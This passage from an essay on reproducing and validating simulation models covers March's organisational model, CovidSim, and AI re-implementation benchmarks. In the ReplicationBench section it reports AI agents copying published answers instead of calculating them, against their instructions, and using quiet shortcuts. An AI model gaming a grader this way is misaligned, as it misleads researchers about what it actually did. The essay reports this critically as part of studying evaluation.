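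Chanda would rather have journals promise space for failed replications, with a right of reply for the original authors. This would make a mismatch publishable and remove some of the pressure to match. It would also slightly reward careless re-implementation, since a programmer's own bug can produce a mismatch. The right of reply is therefore an important part of the proposal.

*The code is the model* rejects the assumption behind this dispute, that a model's specification and its program are separate. It borrows from software engineering the idea that the code is the design, and argues that scientific code would improve if it got more attention and scrutiny. On this view, a program cannot depart from its model, but it can still differ from the description in the article. Most readers will learn the theory from the article, so calling the code the model would not have helped those who knew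 March's work only from the text.

Miłkowski and colleagues are less hostile to open code than Chanda, but they deny that sharing all of it solves the problem. A program may still fail to run, or give different results, if the compiler or a software library has changed. Sharing too much material can also overwhelm reviewers. *The Journal of Neuroscience* stopped accepting supplementary material in 2010. According to Miłkowski and colleagues, reviewers had been asking for code, and authors had sent so much that the reviewers could not judge its quality.

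They propose that an article contain everything someone needs to rebuild the model and judge how it relates to its target, and nothing else. The full code and data should go into a public repository. Which information is relevant depends on the phenomenon, so no checklist can specify it in advance. Authors also cannot always tell which details matter, as the order of events in the ethnocentrism model showed.

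Miłkowski and colleagues add that authors should not normally have to specify the exact computing platform, because a model whose results depend on it is probably poorly coded. This standard is reasonable for a model of a few hundred agents but too strict for fluid dynamics, where Mesnard and Barba's results changed with the version of a standard library.

### March's model of exploration and exploitation

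The best test of these arguments is March's 1991 model, which Chanda and Miller could not reproduce from the published text. In that text, reality is a list of facts, each either 1 or −1. Each member of an organisation has a belief or no opinion about each fact, and the organisation has its own official beliefs. In every period, members adopt official beliefs with a certain probability, and the official beliefs move towards those of the members who know more about reality than the organisation does.

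March's best-known result is that an organisation can end up knowing more if its members are slow to adopt its official beliefs. Members who conform quickly lose their unusual but correct beliefs before the organisation has learned from them.

Several common checks would probably have missed the three features in which March's program departed from this text:

- Re-running March's program would have reproduced his graphs, because the three features were in the program.
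- Someone who read the program first might have taken the features for implementation details.
- A re-implementer who checked only for relational alignment might have declared success, since March's findings pointed in the same direction with or without the features.
- A re-implementer who was free to adjust settings might have brought the graphs together without discovering why they differed.

Writing a program from the text alone and comparing its graphs closely with the originals revealed a mismatch, but Chanda and Miller needed March's code to identify the three features.

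Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, therefore call public code "necessary, but not sufficient" for validating earlier models. They recommend starting from the published description and consulting the original program only to explain divergent results. Chanda's later claim that disclosure is unnecessary fits this advice if it means only that a re-implementer can discover a mismatch without the code. Chanda acknowledges that the code is usually a great help in finding the cause. The March case thus supports reading the code second more than it supports leaving it unpublished.

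Even complete agreement between the text and the program would not have established March's broader conclusion. Chanda cites a 2018 study, written with other colleagues, which found that one important result reversed when the organisation had less human capital. Any number of programs using March's settings could have matched his graphs without revealing this reversal.

### Drummond's objection to re-running code

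If a re-run would have missed all three features in March's program, why should scientists bother with re-runs? Chris Drummond, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2009 that they should not. His workshop paper, *Replicability is not Reproducibility: Nor is it Good Science*, led many computer scientists to swap the two terms. Drummond used "replicability" for repeating an experiment exactly and "reproducibility" for getting the same result after changing something. He argued that a result becomes more credible by surviving changes, and concluded that replicability was not worth having because exact repetition avoids them.

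The usual answer is that re-running code is a minimum standard. Roger Peng argued this in 2011 for studies that are impractical to repeat independently. Miłkowski and colleagues, who largely share Drummond's priorities, add that running the code can reveal misprints in an article's figures and tables. Donoho pointed out that a working copy of the original program also helps researchers trace disagreements between programs.

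Drummond is right that we learn little from a successful re-run, but we can learn a lot from a failed one. If the authors' own code does not produce their figures, they published the wrong version, left out a setting or relied on some feature of their computer. Readers should know this before anyone spends months re-implementing the simulation. Re-running is worth doing because it takes little effort and sometimes fails. But a success does not confirm the result, and rewarding successes would encourage people to think it does.

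### Reproducible errors and irreproducible truths

Agreement that survives changes, the kind Drummond prefers, can also mislead. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2019), Berna Devezer and colleagues used mathematics to study an imagined community of scientists searching for the true model behind some data. The scientists propose models, test them against new data and keep the ones that do better. Devezer and colleagues found that such a community may fail to settle on the true model even when its results are reproducible, and that irreproducible results can be true. The outcome depends on the scientists' mix of research strategies, their statistical methods, the complexity of the true model and the strength of the signal in the data.

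Their work is itself partly an agent-based simulation, but this doesn't weaken their argument. They claim only that reproducibility and truth don't always go together, and a correct program in which the two diverge is enough to show that.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how it can happen. Two laboratories each take 25 measurements per study and report an effect if their average is significantly above zero in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1, so the average has a standard error of 0.2.

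| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.2 | 0 |
| Error in the instrument | None | Reads 0.8 too high |
| Chance that a study reports an effect | 26% | 99% |

Laboratory A is right that there is an effect but usually fails to find it again, while Laboratory B is wrong but almost always repeats its result. A journal that judged the two by how often they could repeat their findings would prefer Laboratory B's false finding.

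"Reproducing" a result here means collecting new data, which re-implementing a simulation does not require. When two programs give matching results, a false assumption in the conceptual model they share corresponds to Laboratory B's faulty instrument.

### Re-implementation by AI systems

Until recently, few people would spend weeks rebuilding a model just to report a match, so the work required gave some protection against pursuing agreement for its own sake. AI systems can now write such a program in minutes. *A Dual-LLM Supervised Workflow for Replicating Agent-based Models* (2026), for example, proposes using two language models to move simulations from NetLogo to Mesa, a Python toolkit.

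In *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on the simulation of predators, prey and grass from Fachada's group's earlier work on comparing outputs. Each language model had six attempts to turn a complete description in the ODD format into a Python program, without web search or other tools. The researchers first ran each program for five steps to catch obvious failures, then ran those that passed 30 times for 4,000 steps under each of two groups of settings. They compared the whole output with that of the NetLogo original and counted a program as a success if they found no significant difference under either group.

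Of the 35 programs that completed the full runs, 20 succeeded. The other 15 ran without errors but gave the wrong results, and a user who checked only that the program ran would not have noticed. The first column of figures in the table gives the successes by Fachada and colleagues' own standard. The other two apply a more lenient standard and a stricter one to their published p-values.

| Language model (six attempts each) | Successes | If only the first group of settings counted | If p-values below 0.05, not 0.01, counted as mismatches |
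|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 23 | 17 |

Three programs that clearly failed under the second group of settings would have passed if only the first group had been used. The second group produces denser populations, in which agents interact more and small mistakes have larger effects. The three programs that the stricter threshold would reject may be correct, because chance alone produces some p-values below 0.05. Mistral Large could have scored anywhere from one to five out of six, depending on choices of settings and threshold that most readers would skip over.

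The tests cover models available by July 2025, which newer ones have overtaken, so the failure rates are out of date. The description was also unusually good, and Fachada and colleagues expect worse results from the incomplete descriptions common in published work.

Matching output also showed little about how the programs worked. One successful program written by Grok 3 averaged more than seven and a half hours per run under the second group of settings, while the NetLogo original took 20 seconds.

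### Grading AI agents on published results

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scores AI agents by their agreement with published results. It divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by an author of the relevant paper. Some tasks take an expert minutes and others weeks. In one of the hardest, an agent must rebuild the method that the cosmological simulation code Abacus uses to calculate gravity, and report the method's typical error. The agent receives the data and a copy of the article without the relevant results, and passes if its numbers fall within a tolerance that the authors chose.

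The best of the seven AI models tested, all from 2025, was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored an average of 22 percent. When Ye and colleagues left the answers in the articles, some agents scored at least 15 to 20 percent higher by copying the numbers instead of calculating them. They did this against their instructions, often after several failed attempts. This is a plain example of adversarial Goodhart. Removing the answers and improving the prompts stopped the copying, as far as the researchers could tell.

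Subtler failures are harder to prevent. In *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025), the project's lead author quotes an expert who found that an agent had "estimated via visual inspection" instead of fitting a model to the data. Agents often disclosed such shortcuts in their comments, but other errors were visible only to specialists. The lead author worries about a future with plentiful AI output that looks acceptable to almost everyone but is slightly wrong.

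Grading by the final number also treats the published result as correct, which would be a problem even if no agent cheated. If March's model had been one of the tasks, an agent that programmed the model exactly as the text describes it would have failed, while one that guessed the three hidden features would have passed. Ye and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing reproducible papers and working with their authors. The risk would grow if developers trained AI systems on large numbers of unchecked papers, because the systems would learn to reach the published number even when the published method does not produce it.

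### Whether an AI system is independent of the original code

Wilensky and Rand's advice not to read the original code first is hard to apply to an AI system, because its user often cannot find out whether that code was in its training data.

Fachada and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their simulation's description has been public since 2015, along with versions in NetLogo, Java and C. They know of no public version in Python, so the language models could not have recalled one. But a model that had learned from the Java version could carry that version's interpretation of an ambiguous sentence, or even a mistake, into Python. The many failures suggest that most of the models were not reproducing a known solution, but they are weaker evidence about GPT-4.1, which succeeded every time.

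Ye and colleagues tested whether the agents had memorised the answers by taking away their ability to run code and making them guess. The agents were right less than 9 percent of the time. This is useful evidence that they had not memorised the numbers, but an agent could still have memorised how a paper's program worked without memorising the paper's results.

In the earlier worked example, agreement between independent programs raised the probability that the first was correct from 0.8 to about 0.985. Now suppose there is a 0.3 probability that the second program repeats the first one's logic, including any faults, and so always agrees with it. The probability of agreement is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.867 if the first program is correct, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335 if it is faulty. Agreement now raises the probability that the first program is correct only to about 0.91.

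Asking several AI systems would help less than it seems, because they may have learned from the same public code. Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues found that, even without such code, AI-written programs share more failures than chance would produce.

Fachada and colleagues point out that only a new, unpublished simulation would eliminate the risk that an AI system has already seen it, but that designing and validating one would take a lot of work. An easier test would be to change one rule in a published description, such as how soon grass grows back, and see whether the AI system's program follows the new rule or the old one. If it follows the old one, the system is drawing on something other than the description, and its agreement with the original should count for little.

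## What tests the theory itself

An AI system could rebuild a simulation perfectly without seeing the original code, but its program would contain no new information about the target system. That information has to come from observation. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that even observations can only support a model of a natural system, never prove it true. When they call "verification" of such models impossible, they mean proving them true, not checking their code.

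### Different models with the same output

One of their reasons is that natural systems are open, so a model never includes everything that affects them. A hydrologist who models groundwater, for example, needs to know how easily water passes through the rock. Field measurements usually cover a much smaller scale than the model's cells, which may be kilometres across. If the model fails to fit the data, the fault may lie in the values used for the rock and not in the theory.

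A good fit is even harder to interpret, because errors may cancel, as in the example with Euler's method, and because two models can fit the same data even when neither contains a numerical error.

A simple epidemic model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that people stay infectious for D days on average, and that each infects R₀ others when nobody is immune. In the simplest model of this kind, early infections grow at a daily rate of:

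r = (R₀ − 1) / D

If cases double every four days, r is about 0.173 per day. Two modellers who assume different values of D can both match this rate by choosing different values of R₀.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious period (D) | 5 days | 10 days |
| R₀ | 1.87 | 2.73 |
| Early doubling time | 4 days | 4 days |
| Cut in contacts needed to stop growth | 46% | 63% |
| Result of halving contacts | Cases halve every 52 days | Cases double every 19 days |

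The early case counts cannot distinguish the models, but if a government halved contacts, the epidemic would end under only one of them.

Two management researchers investigated how serious this problem is by simulating the modelling process. They started from an experiment by the psychologist Alex Bavelas, in which five people who cannot communicate each choose a number in secret, and repeat this until their numbers add up to 17. The researchers' theory was that people choose at random between 3 and 4, and their "true" model had five agents that did so with equal probability. They then listed other strategies that a programmer might reasonably use to represent the same theory, such as choosing 4 with a probability of only 0.4, or choosing at random once and then alternating. They combined five strategies in different ways to obtain 90 models.

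They recorded how many rounds each model needed to reach 17, and used three statistical tests to compare the results with those of the true model. The table shows how one of these tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, performed on the 71 models they considered viable.

| Games played by each model | Models that the test could not distinguish from the true one |
|---|---|
| 40 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
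| 150,000 | 2 |

Axtell and colleagues also used forty runs for their larger grid of villages. With 150,000 games, only the true model passed all three tests, but nobody could collect that many from real groups. The proportions also depend on which alternative strategies the researchers included. Researchers could tell some of the models apart with fewer games by looking at individual choices. An agent that alternates never picks 3 twice in a row, so a person who did would not be following that strategy.

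Oreskes and colleagues conclude that confirmation is always partial. The more observations a model fits, and the more varied they are, the more likely it is to be sound, but another model might also fit them all. In the literature that Rykiel (1996) surveyed, some ecologists thought validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others held that modellers could only show a model to be invalid. They disagreed partly about what "validation" means. If it means checking that a model is good enough for its purpose, a model can pass without anyone proving it true. No scientific theory about the world can meet the standard of proof that Oreskes and colleagues have in mind, so simulations are not unusual in failing to meet it.

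### Changing the supposed cause

The most direct test of a claim about mechanism is to remove or alter the mechanism in the program, as Edmonds and Hales did with the tag model's donation rule. The test can mislead if two features are each enough to produce the result. Removing either one alone changes nothing, and the modeller may wrongly conclude that neither matters. It is also hard to remove only one thing. A modeller who closes the schools in an epidemic model has to decide where the children go instead, and the result may depend on that decision.

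Changing something inside the program doesn't test whether the mechanism operates in the world. To test that, researchers have to change the cause in the target system, as Sayin and colleagues did when they put real locusts in a virtual swarm. In the epidemic example, halving people's contacts would show which model was wrong.

Such experiments are often impossible or unethical, and events that resemble them seldom change only one thing at a time. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, notes in his statement to the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023) that researchers have rarely tested measures such as social distancing in randomised trials. People also changed their behaviour during the pandemic in response to official messages and their own sense of the risk. If cases fall after a government closes schools, the closure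 may not be the reason.

### Matching several patterns at once

In 2005 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues recommended pattern-oriented modelling, in which the modeller collects several patterns observed in the target system, preferably at different scales, and keeps only the versions of the model that reproduce all of them. A single pattern may be weak evidence because many models can reproduce it, but few can reproduce the whole set.

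In the earlier example, a fit with the data raised the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.75 at most. If the model also fits a second, independent pattern that is equally informative, the probability rises to 0.9, and fitting a third such pattern raises it to about 0.96.

The ecologists Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey used six patterns in the behaviour of stream trout to compare three rules for how a fish chooses its habitat. Two of the rules, maximising immediate growth and maximising immediate survival, each missed at least one pattern. The third, in which fish weighed food against danger over a longer period, reproduced all six.

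Comparing a model with several observed patterns can test its theory's claims about the world, but the strength of the test depends on the patterns being independent. Hospital admissions follow infections, so a model that reproduces one curve will probably reproduce the other whether or not it describes transmission correctly. A model with many adjustable settings can also fit several patterns even if its theory is false, so each fit is weaker evidence for the theory.

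Validation is especially difficult when a simulation's agents are language models, and recent reviews call it the field's central unresolved problem. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared such agents with people in a game in which players contribute to a shared fund. Eight of the eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, but none matched them at the end.

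### Predicting new data

A modeller who has tuned a program to some data can test it on data not used in the tuning. Hydrologists often do this by splitting their records in two, tuning the program on one half and testing it on the other. Oreskes and colleagues object that the program usually matches the second half poorly, and that modellers then adjust the settings again, so the second half is also used for tuning.

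Forecasts of events that have not yet happened are harder to compromise in this way. A review of five studies that checked groundwater models against later events found that none of the models had made accurate predictions. Some had misrepresented the system from the start. In other cases, conditions such as the climate had changed unexpectedly, so the failed predictions do not show that the theory of how water moves through rock was wrong.

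An accurate forecast has a similar weakness. Models A and B predict the same number of cases next week, so a correct forecast would support both equally. New data test a claim about the world only where rival explanations make different predictions.

### Testing assumptions and comparing rivals

Researchers can also test a model's assumptions without running it. Bryson and colleagues did this by looking up how often subordinate macaques defeat dominant ones. In the epidemic example, a study of how long patients remain infectious would help researchers choose between the two models, even though it could not predict the number of cases.

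Checking a model's assumptions against evidence about the target system is the most direct test of the claim that the system works as the model does, but a false assumption does not always invalidate the result. Every model simplifies, for instance by treating all people of the same age alike, and some simplifications hardly affect the result in question. A model can also leave out something important even if all its assumptions are true.

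All these tests are more informative when the modeller has a rival explanation to compare. Oreskes and colleagues even say that modellers can legitimately discuss only a model's relative performance, against data, other models and their own expectations. Comparing rivals cannot show that the best one is right, because the right explanation may not be among them. If two models fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one, but Oreskes and colleagues see little evidence that simple accounts are more likely to be true.

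### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2020 that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not simply how accurately it represents its target. Adequacy depends on the target, who will use the model, how they will use it and in what circumstances. A very detailed model may be too slow for its purpose. Ferguson explains that CovidSim, his group's simulation of individual people, needed too much computing to be refitted repeatedly to new data during an epidemic, so the group built a simpler model, SirCovid, for that job.

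On Parker's view, the question "is the theory correct?" splits into several narrower ones. Models A and B are both adequate for predicting next week's cases, so someone with that purpose need not know which is right. At most one of them is adequate for deciding how far to cut contacts. To explain why the epidemic grows as it does, a model has to be right about the mechanism, at least in the respects that matter to the explanation. A modeller who makes a claim about the world therefore cannot use adequacy for purpose to avoid asking whether the theory is correct.

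Oreskes and colleagues had already questioned the idea of adequacy in 1994, when engineers were using models to assess a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Some engineers wanted a model that was adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, but the regulations themselves might not have been adequate. A hydrologist had suggested relaxing the performance criterion if no model could meet it. Oreskes and colleagues asked who would decide what was acceptable.

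A modeller can make almost any model adequate by choosing its purpose after seeing the results, which is a serious worry. Stating the purpose and the tolerable error in advance would help, as it does when testing whether two programs are equivalent, but it would not settle whether the purpose was the right one.

### CovidSim

CovidSim became the best-known example of these problems in 2020. Ferguson's group adapted the program from its earlier code for pandemic influenza. It divides a country into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people, each with a household and a school, university or workplace. The group used it for Report 9, published on 16 March 2020, which suggested that up to half a million people could die in the UK if nobody did anything to slow the virus. Report 9 compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which makes it shrink, and concluded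 that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

The group had not published its code, and many people doubted the results. In April it released a restructured version. The Cambridge researcher Stephen Eglen re-ran this version for a certificate from CODECHECK (2020), a project that tests whether published results can be reproduced. According to the University of Cambridge, his output was identical to the files Ferguson had supplied and mostly within 5 percent of the figures in Report 9. Eglen did not review the epidemiology. Like any re-run, the check could not show that the settings were right or that people would behave as the program assumed.

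In a study published in 2021, computational scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań examined the settings in CovidSim. With advice from its developers, they explored 60 of the 940 settings and then varied the 19 that seemed to matter most, running the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. In both scenarios, the simulated government closed schools and imposed social distancing when weekly admissions to intensive care passed one threshold, and lifted these measures when admissions fell below another.

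| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that start and end the measures | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
| Average relative spread of the settings | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification of uncertainty | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

The spread in the table is the standard deviation divided by the average. In the stricter scenario, Report 9 had given a total of 8,700 deaths. The scientists' average was almost twice as high, and totals five or six times as high were possible, though unlikely. Three settings accounted for about half the variation in this scenario and two-thirds in the other: how well social distancing worked, how soon case isolation began, and how long people were infected before they became infectious.

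Neither range of predictions captured the UK's actual deaths well, although the looser scenario came closer. In both, the simulated epidemic started too slowly. The scientists stressed that Report 9 had not claimed to predict how many people would die in the coming months. Their ranges also depended partly on expert judgement about how far each setting might plausibly vary. Because they studied only suppression, they did not measure the uncertainty in the figure of half a million deaths without any measures.

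A team from Edinburgh used the released code to repeat the calculations with the information available in March 2020, and published the results in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* reported that CovidSim had "produced good forecasts". The team's preprint, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, was more qualified, finding that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well if the modellers had assumed a higher initial R₀. This fit was obtained with hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, but it does suggest that the assumed starting speed of the epidemic was a larger problem than the program's basic structure.

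Later research also tested some of CovidSim's assumptions directly. Ferguson acknowledges that the model treated children as no less susceptible than adults, which turned out to be wrong for children under 14 with the first variant of the virus. The model therefore probably overestimated the effect of closing schools, especially primary schools. It also assumed that a third of infections caused no symptoms and that people without symptoms were a third less infectious than those with them. Ferguson calls both assumptions reasonable in hindsight. A review published in November 2020 supports the first, with an estimate of 35 percent, but other reviews found a larger difference in infectiousness than the model assumed. One from September 2020 found that people without symptoms were 65 percent less likely to infect others, and a later one by Ferguson's own group estimated that they were only a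 seventh as infectious as people with symptoms.

Ferguson nevertheless stands by the report's main conclusions, partly because simpler models, including one from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, gave almost identical results for the UK. The government's modelling committee also validated models mainly by comparing them with others developed independently, and nearly always asked at least three groups for results. This is a sensible precaution under time pressure, but the models may share a mistake. For example, CovidSim and SirCovid contained the same model of disease severity, so agreement between them about deaths would have been no evidence that the severity model was right.

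The prediction of half a million deaths is especially hard to judge because the UK did not let the epidemic run unchecked. Ferguson distinguishes forecasts from scenarios, which explore what would happen under a given policy, and warns against treating scenarios as predictions. One way to test a scenario is to find a country that came close to it. Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's, had suggested that frightened people would reduce their contacts without orders and stretch the epidemic out to as long as 18 months. Ferguson cites Bulgaria as evidence against this. After it had lifted most of its restrictions, 0.25 percent of its population died in two months at the end of 2020, a larger share than the UK lost in the first two years of the pandemic. One country, chosen afterwards by a party to the argument, cannot settle the question, but it does at least provide evidence about how people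 behave.

How well CovidSim did also depends on what it was for. Ferguson says Report 9 was mainly educational, meant to explain how mitigation differs from suppression and to show that mitigation would leave hospitals with far more patients than they could treat. A model can be adequate for that and still predict poorly how many people will die by a given date. Ferguson (2023) explains in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that "viable" meant meeting the government's goal of not overwhelming the health service. CovidSim could not show whether that goal justified the social and economic costs of suppression. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that statistics in the UK tended to be presented in ways that exaggerated the risks of the disease and understated those of the response.

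The public inquiry later described another modelled result too confidently. In its summary, it stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The percentage came from Ferguson's evidence and a later paper by Knock and colleagues, not from Report 9. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry that this wording overstated the certainty of the result. The regulator had also learned from Ferguson that the modelled scenario had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that preceded it to earlier dates, so the figure did not measure the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.
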